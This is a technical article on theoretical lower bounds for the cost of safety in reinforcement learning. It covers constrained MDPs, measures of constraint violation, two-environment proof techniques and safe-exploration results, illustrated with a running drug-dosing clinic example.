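# Lower bounds on the cost of safety while learning

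## The learning problem, the ways of measuring safety, and how lower bounds are proved

Lower bounds on the cost of safety while learning are theorems in reinforcement learning theory, which studies how a program can improve its decisions by trying actions and observing the results. The program, called the learner, must stay within a safety limit even though it starts out ignorant of its environment. The cost of safety is the extra data it needs, or the reward it loses while learning, compared with an unrestricted learner. Analysing a particular algorithm gives an upper bound on this cost, whereas a lower bound holds for every possible algorithm, so no new algorithm can beat it.

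The word "safe" has several meanings in this literature, and how much a learner must give up to be safe differs a good deal between them.

### Bandits, Markov decision processes and constraints

The simplest learning problem of this kind is the multi-armed bandit. In each of T rounds, the learner picks one of K actions, or arms, and observes a noisy reward for that arm only. For example, a clinic might treat one patient per round with a low, medium or high dose of a drug. The doses have average benefits of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, but the clinic does not know these numbers. For each patient, it observes the dose's average benefit plus normally distributed noise with variance 1. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same noise model for bandits. This noise is large compared with the differences between the doses' average benefits, so treating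 a single patient reveals almost nothing about which dose is best.

Regret is the total reward lost during learning, compared with always using the best permitted policy. If the clinic has no safety limit, the best policy is to give every patient the high dose, so each patient on the medium dose adds 0.2 to the regret and each patient on the low dose adds 0.4. Let Δ(a) be the gap between arm a and the best arm, and let N(a) be the number of rounds in which the learner chose a. Regret is the sum of Δ(a)N(a) over all arms. To bound it, we count how often a learner has to pick inferior arms before it can rule them out.

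In a Markov decision process (MDP), actions have lasting consequences. Suppose the clinic's patients return every week, in a mild or a severe state, and this week's dose changes the chance of a severe state next week. An MDP has S states and A actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to each next state s′. A bandit is an MDP with one state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random, and its value is its expected total reward. To keep this total finite, theorists either cut the process into episodes of H steps or let it run forever and multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, for a discount factor γ below 1. In the discounted version, 1/(1−γ) serves as the horizon, so with γ = 0.9 roughly ten steps matter.

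A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second expected total that must stay on the right side of a threshold. Suppose the three doses in the one-visit clinic have average side-effect costs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and the limit τ is 0.3. The high dose alone breaks the limit, and the medium dose alone leaves some of the allowance unused. The best permitted policy chooses between the medium and high doses with equal probability, for an average benefit of 0.7 at an average cost of exactly 0.3. No single dose does as well within the limit. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that involves no chance, but a CMDP may not, as Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) stress in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*.

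The limit also changes the benchmark for regret, which is now 0.7 per patient in the clinic, so each patient on the high dose adds −0.1 to the regret. A learner can therefore have negative regret by ignoring the limit, and a regret bound for a CMDP means little without a bound on violations.

Regret suits a learner that acts for real from the start. If the learner can practise first, a more suitable measure is sample complexity, the number of observations or episodes it needs to return, with high probability, a policy within ε of the best permitted one. Many theorems about sample complexity assume the learner has a generative model, a simulator that returns a sample of the next state for any chosen state and action. The clinic could then simulate severe patients on the high dose without waiting for one to arrive or hurting anybody. This removes the problem of exploration, so the remaining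 samples are needed only for estimation.

The two measures are connected because a learner with small regret can return a policy chosen uniformly at random from those it has used, and the expected shortfall of that policy is the average regret per episode. Chen and colleagues calculate that regret of order √(SAH³n) over n episodes yields a policy within ε of the best after about SAH³/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors.

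### Four safety demands

One safety requirement applies only to the policy the learner returns at the end, and ignores what happens during learning. This is reasonable if the learning takes place in a simulator. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two versions. Under relaxed feasibility the returned policy may violate the constraint by up to ε, while under strict feasibility it may not violate it at all. With ε = 0.01, the clinic could return a policy with average side effects of 0.31 under the relaxed version but not under the strict one. Up to logarithmic factors, the relaxed version needs no more samples than learning with no constraint, while the strict version needs more.

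A different requirement is that the total violation during learning be small. How strict this is depends on how violations are summed. Let c_i be the expected cost of the policy that the learner runs in episode i. Net violation is the sum of c_i − τ over all episodes, so very safe episodes offset unsafe ones. Positive violation is the sum of max(0, c_i − τ), which counts only the unsafe episodes.

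Suppose the clinic gives the high dose in one episode and the medium dose in the next. The high-dose episode exceeds the limit by 0.1, and the medium-dose episode stays 0.1 below it. Net violation is 0, positive violation is 0.1, and one of the two episodes is unsafe. Regret is also 0, because the benefits of 0.8 and 0.6 average 0.7. If the clinic alternates like this for 1,000 episodes, regret and net violation are both still 0, but 500 patients receive a dose above the limit.

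Many practical algorithms for CMDPs can behave this way because they are primal-dual. They choose the policy with the best reward after subtracting a penalty λ for each unit of cost, then raise λ after a violation and lower it after an episode whose cost is below the limit. In the clinic, the high and medium doses score the same at λ = 1 (0.8 − 0.4 and 0.6 − 0.2). The high dose scores higher when λ is slightly below 1 and the medium dose when it is slightly above, so the algorithm keeps switching between them. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, attribute the weakness of earlier guarantees to these oscillations, which they also observed in their experiments. The average of the policies converges to the optimum even though the latest policy does not. For the clinic, that average is the fair coin between medium and high, which is the best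 permitted policy. A clinic that alternates therefore passes the test of a safe final policy but fails the test of small positive violation. Efroni and colleagues called this phenomenon "error cancellations" and proved bounds on positive violation for some algorithms; Müller and colleagues later did so for a primal-dual one.

The third demand is about reward and needs no separate cost. Suppose the clinic's default treatment is the medium dose, with an expected benefit of 0.6 per patient. Its managers will tolerate experiments as long as the total benefit never falls below a fraction 1 − α of what the default would have brought. Here α is the baseline slack, the fraction of a default policy's reward that the learner may lose while it explores. With α = 0.1, the first 100 patients must bring an expected benefit of at least 54 instead of 60. If an untested dose might be worthless, at most ten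 of those patients can receive it. Because the guarantee must hold at every moment, none of the first nine patients can receive it.

This line of work is called conservative exploration. Efroni and colleagues describe its usual method as building up a budget with the baseline and then using it for exploratory actions, and they consider the resulting algorithms too cautious to perform well in practice.

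Obedience in every round is the hardest of the four for the learner to meet. Every policy it runs must keep its expected cost within τ, with high probability over the whole of learning. The learner has no budget for violations and cannot offset a policy that exceeds τ with others that stay below it. The clinic may not give the high dose by itself even once, although at the outset it does not know that this dose is over the limit, so it needs a safe policy to start from. Efroni and colleagues note that a 2020 algorithm by Zheng and Ratliff for this demand assumes that the learner has a safe initial policy and already knows the transition probabilities.

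How much room the learner has under these demands depends on how far the safe options are below the limit τ. The Slater margin ζ is the gap between the limit and the cost of the safest possible policy. In the clinic the safest policy is the low dose, with a cost of 0.1, so ζ = 0.2. This margin is a property of the problem, whether or not anyone knows which policy achieves it. The known safe margin m = τ − c0 is the gap between the limit and the cost c0 of a policy known in advance to be safe. If the clinic knows from old records that the medium dose has a cost of 0.2, but knows nothing about the low dose, then m = 0.1. The known safe margin is never larger than the Slater margin, since no known policy can be safer than the safest one.

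| Demand | What counts as failure | What the price turns on | Where its lower bounds appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe final policy | The returned policy breaks the constraint (by more than ε, in the relaxed version) | Slater margin ζ, accuracy ε | *The cost of a final policy that breaks no constraint* |
| Small total violation | The net or the positive sum grows large | Whether the learner knows a safe choice | *How much violation is unavoidable when no safe choice is known* |
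| Reward close to a baseline's | The running total drops below a fraction 1 − α of the baseline's | Baseline slack α | *The cost of never falling far below a baseline* |
| Obedience in every round | Any single round exceeds the limit | Known safe margin m | *Why zero violation requires a known safe choice*; *The cost of obeying the constraint in every round* |

### Two environments that look alike

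The standard way to prove a lower bound is to construct two environments that require different behaviour but are hard to tell apart from a small number of observations. Suppose a new dose has an average side-effect cost of 0.25 in environment P and 0.35 in environment Q, and the environments are otherwise identical. With a limit of 0.3, the learner should accept the dose in P and refuse it in Q. Each observed cost again carries noise with variance 1.

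The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(P, Q) measures how much evidence samples from P provide for distinguishing P from Q. It is the average, over data drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio between the data's probability under P and under Q. It is zero when P and Q are the same. It adds up over independent samples, so the divergence for n samples is n times the divergence for one. For two normal distributions with variance 1 and means a distance d apart, the divergence is d²/2 per sample, a standard fact that *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) lists among its lemmas. The total for n samples is therefore nd²/2.

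The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality turns this total into a probability of error. In the form given in *Data-driven optimal stopping* (2023), it holds for any event A that

P(A) + Q(not A) ≥ ½ exp(−KL(P, Q)).

Let A be the event that the learner refuses the new dose. Then P(A) is the chance of a mistake in environment P, and Q(not A) is the chance of a mistake in environment Q. Their sum is at least ½ exp(−nd²/2), so one of them is at least ¼ exp(−nd²/2). A learner that has taken too few samples can therefore be right in P or in Q, but not reliably in both. This holds for every algorithm because the proof doesn't depend on how the learner reaches its decision.

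With d = 0.1 the divergence is 0.005 per sample, so it takes 100 samples to reach 0.5. With d = 0.01 it is 0.00005 per sample, so it takes 10,000. The average of n such samples has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which equals d at these same sample sizes (0.1 at n = 100 and 0.01 at n = 10,000). With fewer samples, the noise in the average is larger than the difference the learner is trying to detect.

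The table gives the corresponding error rates. Chen and colleagues also give the bound (1 − √(KL/2))/2, which is sharper than the one above when the divergence is small. The fourth column shows the larger of the two bounds. The last column shows the exact error of the best possible test, which compares the observed average with the midpoint between the two candidate means.

| Samples at d = 0.1 | Samples at d = 0.01 | Total divergence | Error that no test can avoid, by the bounds | Error of the best test |
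|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 42% | 44% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 25% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 5 | 0.2% | 6% |

So a difference of 0.1 starts to become detectable at 100 samples. Detecting it with an error of 5% takes about 1,100 samples, and detecting a difference of 0.01 with the same error takes about 108,000. The bounds scale correctly with 1/d², but their constant is loose and becomes looser as the required confidence rises.

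A real learner also chooses which arms to sample, so the divergence between the two possible histories is a sum over arms. Each arm contributes its expected number of pulls under P times the divergence of a single pull. Arms that behave identically in both environments contribute nothing, and *Maximal Objectives in the Multi-armed Bandit with Applications* (2020) uses this by changing only the arm that the learner pulls least.

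A safety constraint can make learning harder through its effect on this sum. An unrestricted learner can pull the doubtful arm any number of times and lose only reward. If that arm might break the limit, a constrained learner has to pull it less often or mix it with something safe, so the evidence that separates P from Q accumulates slowly.

### The rates without a constraint

Any claim that safety increases regret needs a benchmark without the safety requirement. For a bandit with K arms and T rounds, the unavoidable regret is of order √(KT), which the argument above can prove. In the first environment, arm 1 has mean Δ and all the others have mean 0. At least one of the others gets no more than T/(K−1) pulls on average, and the second environment differs only in raising that arm's mean to 2Δ. A learner has regret at least ΔT/2 in the first environment if it pulls arm 1 in at most half of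 the rounds, and in the second if it pulls arm 1 in more than half. The divergence between the histories is at most 2Δ²T/(K−1). Setting Δ = ½√((K−1)/T) makes this at most ½, and the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality then gives a regret of at least about 0.038√((K−1)T) in one of the two environments.

Δ has to be chosen carefully, because a larger gap is easier to detect and a smaller one loses less reward per mistake. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) makes the same compromise with arms that give a reward half the time, except for one whose probability of reward is √(K/T) higher. A learner that cannot find this arm loses √(K/T) in nearly every round, or √(KT) in total. With four arms and 10,000 rounds, the gap is 0.02 and the loss is of order 200. The upper confidence bound algorithm, which always plays the arm whose mean could plausibly be highest,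 achieves the √(KT) rate up to a logarithmic factor, and refined versions remove the factor.

For discounted MDPs with a generative model, the benchmark is SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples, again up to logarithms. Azar and Munos (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved a lower bound of this form for estimating the value of each action and gave an algorithm that matches it. Chen and colleagues extend the result to learning a policy and explain the cubed factor using a toy MDP with two states and one action. In the good state, the learner earns a reward of 1 per step and stays there with probability p. Otherwise it moves permanently to a state with no reward. The value of the good state is 1/(1−γp), and when γ and p are both near 1, a tiny change in p changes this value a lot.

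With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the construction sets p to about 0.963 in one environment and 0.967 in the other, so the good state is worth 7.50 in the first and 7.73 in the second. No estimate is within 0.1 of both values. With 300 samples or fewer, every estimator has more than a 10% chance of being off by more than 0.1 in at least one of the environments. In general, the divergence per sample is of order (1−γ)³ε², so one state-action pair requires on the order of 1/((1−γ)³ε²) samples. The factor SA arises because any of roughly SA state-action pairs might differ in this way, and the learner has to check them all.

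That proof assumes the learner draws the same number of samples everywhere. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) covers learners that choose each query based on earlier answers, and still proves that they need at least (S−2)A/(12288(1−γ)³ε²) queries to succeed with probability 3/4. Such theorems establish how the number of queries needed grows as ε shrinks or the horizon lengthens, but with constants like 1/12288, they give poor estimates of how much data a learner would need in practice.

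### Worst case and individual case

The benchmarks above are minimax lower bounds, meaning that every algorithm does at least that badly on at least one problem in a class. This hard problem may depend on the learner's budget. In the bandit proof, the gap between arms shrinks as T grows, whereas the clinic's high and medium doses differ by 0.2 however many patients it treats.

An instance-dependent lower bound is an amount of regret that every algorithm that learns well across a class of problems must incur on one given problem, expressed in that problem's own quantities. The bound covers only algorithms that learn well because an algorithm that ignores the data can still be right by luck. In the unconstrained example, a clinic that always gives the high dose has no regret, but it would have a great deal if the high dose were useless. Theorists exclude such luck by considering only consistent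 algorithms, whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T on every problem in the class.

For consistent algorithms, *Asymptotically-Optimal Gaussian Bandits with Side Observations* (2025) proves that regret grows at least like log T, times a constant that depends on the problem. The proof again uses two environments, but one of them is now the given problem itself. The other is a copy in which one inferior arm has become slightly better than the best. An algorithm that does well in the copy has to notice the change, so in the original it must keep trying that arm often enough to be sure that no such change has happened. In the plain bandit with unit-variance noise this takes about 2 log(T)/Δ² pulls, which cost Δ each, or 2 log(T)/Δ in total. Over a million rounds the clinic pays about 138 for ruling out the medium dose and 69 for the low one, some 207 altogether. The worst-case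 rate √(KT) for three arms and a million rounds is about 1,700. (The logarithmic bound is a statement about the limit of large T, so at a finite T these figures are only a guide.)

A bound can depend on a safety margin and still be minimax. For a fixed ζ, the bound applies to the hardest CMDP among all those with Slater margin ζ, so it varies with ζ. The strict-feasibility bound of Vaswani and colleagues is of this type, although they call it problem-dependent.

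## Why zero violation requires a known safe choice

A learner that must obey the limit in every round has to make its first choice before it has seen any data. Unless the learner already knows a safe choice, no algorithm can guarantee that this first choice obeys the limit.

### No first move is safe everywhere

Suppose the clinic has N drugs it has never tried. One is safe, with an average side-effect cost of 0.2, which is below the limit of 0.3. Each of the others has an average cost of 0.5. There are N possible environments, one for each drug that might be the safe one. The clinic has no observations before the first patient arrives, so it must choose the first drug the same way in all N environments.

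The clinic may choose at random. Let p_i be the probability that it picks drug i for the first patient. These N probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is no larger than 1/N. In the environment where only that drug is safe, the first patient receives an unsafe drug with probability at least 1 − 1/N. This lower bound is 50% for two drugs, 90% for ten and 99% for a hundred.

Choosing the drug at random doesn't avoid this problem, even though the limit applies to a policy's expected cost. A policy that gives the safe drug with probability p has an expected cost of 0.5 − 0.3p, which is within the limit only if p is at least 2/3. No policy can give two different drugs with probability 2/3 each, so every policy is safe in at most one of the N environments. The earlier argument about drugs therefore applies to policies too.

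The bound holds even without noise. A clinic that could measure exactly how safe a drug is after one use would still have to choose the first drug blindly. Knowing that some drug is safe by a clear margin doesn't help either, since the Slater margin is 0.1 in all N environments. The bound is lower when more of the drugs are safe. If k of the N drugs are safe and the clinic has no idea which, the bound falls to 1 − k/N. With nine safe drugs out of ten, the first patient still has a 10% chance of getting an unsafe drug.

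*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls a two-action version of this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner cannot tell which is which. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes safety without prior knowledge as generally ill-posed.

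The results of Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, show how much depends on knowing a safe policy and not merely on its existence. If the learner knows a strictly safe policy, their algorithm has zero violation with high probability, and its regret is of order √K over K episodes, up to logarithmic factors. If the learner knows only that such a policy exists, they guarantee a bounded total violation instead. (The next section asks how small that total can be.)

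### A safe action with no room to spare

Now suppose the clinic does know a safe drug, but the drug's cost of 0.3 is exactly at the limit. This old drug has a benefit of 0.6. A new drug has a benefit of 0.8, and its cost is 0.2 in environment A and 0.4 in environment B. The clinic knows all of this except which environment it is in.

In B, a policy that gives the new drug with probability w has an expected cost of 0.3 + 0.1w, which exceeds the limit whenever w is above zero. If the clinic must keep all its policies within the limit with probability 95%, then in B it can have at most a 5% chance of ever choosing a policy with w above zero. Until it chooses one, it observes only the old drug, which behaves identically in A and B. Its chance of ever trying the new drug is therefore at most 5% in A too.

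But in A the new drug is safe, and each patient on the old drug adds 0.2 to the regret. The expected regret is at least 0.95 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 190 over a thousand patients and 190,000 over a million. It grows linearly because the divergence between A and B is zero while the clinic stays with the old drug, so treating more patients with it doesn't help the clinic tell A from B.

*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) generalizes this argument. It concerns the set of actions that are safe under every constraint function the learner still considers possible. If observing these actions could never establish that another action is safe, and each of them is worse than the best permitted action by at least c\*, then any learner that is safe in every round has regret of at least c\*T. This holds even if the learner is told the exact value of the constraint function for every action in the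 set. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) also reports that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can combine sublinear regret with a high probability of safety in every round, even in simple bandits.

### What the escaping assumptions supply

To avoid both results, a learner needs a safe start, meaning a policy that is safe in every environment it considers possible, and a way to learn about untested options without exceeding the limit. The clinic with ten untried drugs lacks a safe start, while the clinic whose old drug is at the limit lacks only a safe way to learn.

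Researchers make various assumptions to fill these gaps, and several of them fill only one.

| What the learner has in advance | Safe start | Way to learn about untested options |
|---|---|---|
| A policy with a known margin, and a cap on costs | The known policy | Use an untested option rarely enough to stay within the margin |
| Costs that are linear in an action's features | None | Calculate the costs of untested actions from those of tested ones |
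| Costs that change smoothly between similar actions | None | Bound the costs of an action's neighbours |
| The option to abstain | Abstaining | None |
| A policy that is safe under every plausible model | That policy | Only through a model that generalises from the data |
| A mentor to ask for help | The mentor's action, if the mentor is safe | Observe what the mentor does |

A known margin is useful because the constraint limits an average. Suppose the old drug's cost is 0.2 instead of 0.3, and no drug has a cost above 1. A policy that gives the new drug with probability w then has an expected cost of at most 0.2 + 0.8w, so w can be as large as 1/8 without exceeding the limit of 0.3, however bad the new drug is. Giving the new drug to one patient in eight is enough to learn about it. A smaller margin allows fewer patients to receive it and so slows learning, by an amount that a later section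 works out. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* assumes that the learner knows both a strictly safe policy and its costs, on the grounds that many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint.

Linear costs let the learner draw conclusions about actions it has never taken, but it may still need a margin. Suppose a treatment combines two drugs in amounts x₁ and x₂, and its cost is k₁x₁ + k₂x₂, where k₁ and k₂ are unknown. From patients who receive only drug 1, the clinic can learn k₁ but not k₂. To learn k₂, it has to add a little of drug 2, which it can't do safely if the treatment is already at the limit.

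*Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2019) makes the same point for a setting where the expected reward must stay above a threshold b in every round. The learner has a baseline arm with an expected reward of at least b₀, and it can safely explore near that arm only if b is strictly below b₀. Where the learner can explore, linearity greatly reduces its loss. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019) proves that its algorithm has worst-case regret of order T^(2/3) log T, so the average loss per round goes to zero, whereas in the old-drug example it stayed at about 0.2.

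In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) model an agent that sees an input in each round and either commits to a policy it already has or abstains for a reward of 0. Abstaining is a safe way to start, but it doesn't reveal what committing would have earned. Liaw and Plaut therefore also assume that the reward for committing changes smoothly with the input and is positive at one familiar input.

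In robotics, the safe start is now often a policy that engineers prepare in advance from old data or a simulator. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) start with a set of plausible models of the system and a cautious policy that they assume is safe under all of them. During an episode, their algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy. If the sum is below the safety budget, the learner takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it switches to the cautious policy. They prove that with high probability every episode satisfies the safety constraint.

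Vignola and colleagues require slightly more of the starting policy, which must be safe by a positive margin under every model in the initial set. Both papers also assume the system is regular enough that data from one region is informative about others.

These assumptions exclude the example with N drugs, because if the plausible set contained all ten versions of the clinic, no policy would be safe in all of them. The hard part is then justifying the set. An engineer who uses a simulator has to know how much it can differ from the real system, and if the real system lies outside the set, the safety theorem no longer applies.

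### The learner can only reach what it can certify

Even with a safe start and smooth costs, a learner may never find the best permitted action. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) showed this in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, which introduced the SafeOpt algorithm. The learner looks for the maximum of an unknown function f, and every point x it tries must satisfy f(x) ≥ h. It starts with a seed set of points known to be safe and a known Lipschitz constant L, which means that f can change by at most L per unit of distance.

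If the learner has measured f at x′ to within an error of ε, it can certify any point x for which

f(x′) − ε − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h,

where d is the distance between the two points. Newly certified points can then certify others. The reachable set is everything the learner obtains by repeating this step indefinitely.

For example, let f(x) be a patient's score on x milligrams of a drug. The score must stay at 0.3 or above, and it changes by at most 0.1 per milligram. The clinic knows that 2 mg is safe and measures a score of 0.5 there. Ignoring measurement error, this certifies every dose within (0.5 − 0.3)/0.1 = 2 mg, so everything up to 4 mg. Within this range, the clinic finds a score of 0.55 at 3 mg, which certifies doses up to 5.5 mg. But from 3 mg onwards the true score falls by 0.1 per milligram, so it is exactly 0.3 at 5.5 mg, and the expansion stops. (With a measurement error of ε = 0.05,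 it would stop at 5 mg.)

Suppose the score dips to 0.2 at 7 mg and then climbs to 0.9 at 14 mg. The clinic will never find this out. It settles for 0.55 and loses 0.35 per patient compared with the best safe dose, however many patients it treats. Another clinic that already knew 14 mg was safe would get 0.9 straight away. A safe dose can also block the clinic's progress. If the drug came only in 2 mg steps, the clinic could not conclude from a score of 0.45 at 4 mg that 6 mg was safe, whatever the true score there.

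Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt with the best point in the reachable set rather than the global maximum. They prove that, with high probability, it tries only safe points and eventually identifies one whose value is within ε of that reachable best. Their bound on the number of samples grows with the size of the reachable set and with 1/ε², multiplied by factors that depend on the function's complexity. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) instead defines reachability by what a statistical model of f would eventually classify as safe if the learner kept reducing its uncertainty over the safe set. Under this definition, the target still depends on where the learner starts.

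This limit depends on the constraint applying to every dose. If the clinic only had to keep the average score of its policy above 0.3, and knew how low any score could go, it could give a small fraction of patients 14 mg, which is beyond the unsafe range.

When actions have lasting consequences, each action must also leave the learner able to stay safe afterwards. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, study this problem for deterministic systems. Their learner has an uncertain model, which gives a set of possible next states for every state and action, and they assume this set always contains the true next state. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs in which every state satisfies the constraint and every possible next state has at least one action that is also in the zone, so a learner that keeps choosing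 actions from the zone can stay safe forever.

Yang and colleagues' algorithm finds the largest zone for the current model, refines the model using data from that zone, and repeats until the zone can't grow and the model can't improve. They argue that a maximum zone can expand only if data from inside it improve the model outside it, which requires some form of continuity. They consider safe exploration "almost impossible" without a model.

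### Mistakes with no second chance

In the examples so far, each violation did a limited amount of harm. A clinic that can identify a safe drug after one use might harm nine patients before finding the one safe drug among ten, but it can then use that drug forever. If a wrong choice closed the clinic, no later patient would benefit. In the Heaven or Hell problem, any learner has at least a 50% chance of picking the wrong action in one of the two environments, so its expected regret there is at least half of the total reward at stake over T rounds.

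A known margin also allows less experimentation when the possible harm is large. With a margin of 0.1 and a known drug whose cost is 0.2, the clinic could try the new drug on one patient in eight if no cost exceeded 1. If costs could reach 100, it could try the new drug on only about one patient in a thousand, and if costs had no cap, it couldn't try the new drug at all. Liaw and Plaut observe that earlier methods with a safe fallback generally rely on both a known margin and bounded violations.

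In a model with no limit on how large losses can be, an algorithm that always commits in the first round can provably have infinite expected regret if inputs are, on average, infinitely far from the familiar one. Ordinary bandit algorithms always commit in the first round, since they begin by trying every arm.

Caution alone isn't enough either. Suppose there are T = 1,000 rounds and every input is at a distance of 1,000 from the familiar one. Committing earns either 1 every time or −999 every time, and both are consistent with a reward that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. If the two cases are equally likely, an agent that ever commits has an expected regret of at least 499.5, because its first attempt has a 50% chance of losing 999. An agent that never commits has an expected regret of 500. So no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret when the inputs move further away as T grows.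 If the inputs instead come independently from one fixed distribution, the algorithm that Liaw and Plaut propose achieves sublinear regret, although their bound grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a broader result in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current situation, in every environment that a computer program could describe. This standard is weak in one respect, because an agent stuck in a trap meets it if nothing better is possible from inside the trap.

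Cohen and colleagues nevertheless prove that such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or become incapacitated, meaning that it loses the ability to bring about its own destruction. They assume that the true environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever.

The proof again uses two environments that look alike. Suppose the agent tries some course of action 500 times and then gives up on it. Another environment might behave identically for those 500 attempts but give the maximum reward forever after the 501st. An agent that stopped at 500 would fall short of the optimum there, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying everything. If one of the things it tries has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7%, and this approaches zero as the attempts continue.

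The theorem covers agents that can't exclude any computable environment in advance, so one way to avoid its result is to give up asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that can always get a reward of 0.5, or test an action that may at some unknown time start to give a reward of 1. After a failed test at step 100, the agent assigns at most a 1 in 103 chance to another test succeeding. A failed test loses it a step's reward, so it stops testing. It may miss something better, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable given the risks of exploring.

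An agent that doesn't know a safe choice can also ask someone who does. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) let an agent consult a mentor. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of all payoffs is the probability of surviving to the end. They also assume that the mentor's action for one input is nearly as good for similar inputs.

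Even so, they prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. Their proof divides the possible inputs into sections, so that an answer in one section doesn't help in another. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections contain no question, and in those the agent guesses wrongly about half the time. In their construction with L = 1, each wrong guess adds at most 1 in 20,000 to the risk of catastrophe, and half that on average. But about 450,000 wrong guesses reduce the chance of avoiding catastrophe to below 1 in 10,000.

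The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes. For one-dimensional inputs, the positive result gives regret that shrinks like T^(−1/3) and a number of questions that grows like T^(5/6), up to logarithmic factors. At a million rounds, these rates are 0.01 and 100,000, before constants. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extended the approach to MDPs with irreversible transitions and infinitely many states, where regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than T. Their regret compares the agent with its mentor, so low regret does not make the agent safe if the mentor is unsafe.

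## How much violation is unavoidable when no safe choice is known

A learner that knows no safe choice can't guarantee zero violation, so it can at best keep the total violation small. How small the total can be depends on which violations count towards it.

### Counting every unsafe step

Net violation and positive violation are both based on a policy's expected cost over a whole episode. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) uses a stricter measure. In its model, each state s has a cost c(s) and is unsafe if this cost exceeds the limit τ. The step-wise violation is the sum of max(0, c(s) − τ) over every state the learner visits.

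Suppose a treatment always puts a patient in a state with a cost of 0.4 in the first week and one with a cost of 0.1 in the second, and the limit is 0.3 per week. The total cost is 0.5, which is below the two-week limit of 0.6, so the positive violation for the episode is 0. The step-wise violation is 0.1, because the second week's lower cost doesn't offset the first week's excess.

The learner starts without knowing the costs or the transition probabilities, and it observes a state's cost, with noise, only when it reaches that state. Xiong and colleagues assume that at least one policy never reaches an unsafe state. Such a policy must also avoid safe states from which every action might lead to an unsafe one.

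Let K be the number of episodes and H the number of steps in each, so T = HK is the total number of steps. Xiong and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's expected regret is at most HK/24 on every problem, then on some problem its expected step-wise violation is at least of order √(ST). The condition on regret is weak, because a learner can meet it while losing about 4% of the largest possible reward in every episode.

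The hard problem is a tree with n leaves. The learner spends the first third of each episode moving down the tree through safe states that give no reward, then stays at one leaf for the rest of the episode. The cost limit is 1/2. Leaf 1 has a cost of 1/2 and gives no reward. Every other leaf gives a reward of 1 per step but has a cost of 1/2 + Δ, so it is slightly unsafe. The alternative environment is the same except that one of the unsafe leaves, leaf j, has a cost of 1/2, which makes it safe.

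The learner should always go to leaf 1 in the first environment, where it earns nothing, and to leaf j in the alternative. If it goes to leaf 1 in more than half of the episodes in the alternative, its regret is at least HK/3, so an algorithm that meets the regret condition can do this with probability at most 1/8.

The proof then takes the following steps:

1. In the first environment, at least one of the rewarding leaves gets no more than K/(n−1) expected visits. Xiong and colleagues choose this one as leaf j.
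2. Let M = 2T/3 be the number of steps spent at leaves. With Δ = √((n−1)/(4M)), the divergence between the two environments is at most 1.
3. By the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, the probability of going to leaf 1 in at most half of the episodes in the first environment, plus the probability of going there in more than half in the alternative, is at least 1/(2e), or about 0.184.
4. The second of these probabilities is at most 0.125, so the first is at least 0.059.
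5. In that case, the learner spends at least M/2 steps at unsafe leaves, and each step adds Δ.

The expected violation is therefore at least 0.059 × MΔ/2, or about 0.015√((n−1)M). With 101 leaves and a million steps at leaves, Δ is 0.005 and the violation is at least 147. With a hundred times as many steps, Δ is 0.0005 and the lower bound is ten times as large, at 1,470.

The square root comes from the same trade-off in Δ as in the bandit lower bound. Ruling out all n leaves adds about n/Δ to the violation, but T steps can add at most TΔ. These are equal at Δ = √(n/T), where both are √(nT). At least half of the tree's S states are leaves, so √(nT) is of order √(ST).

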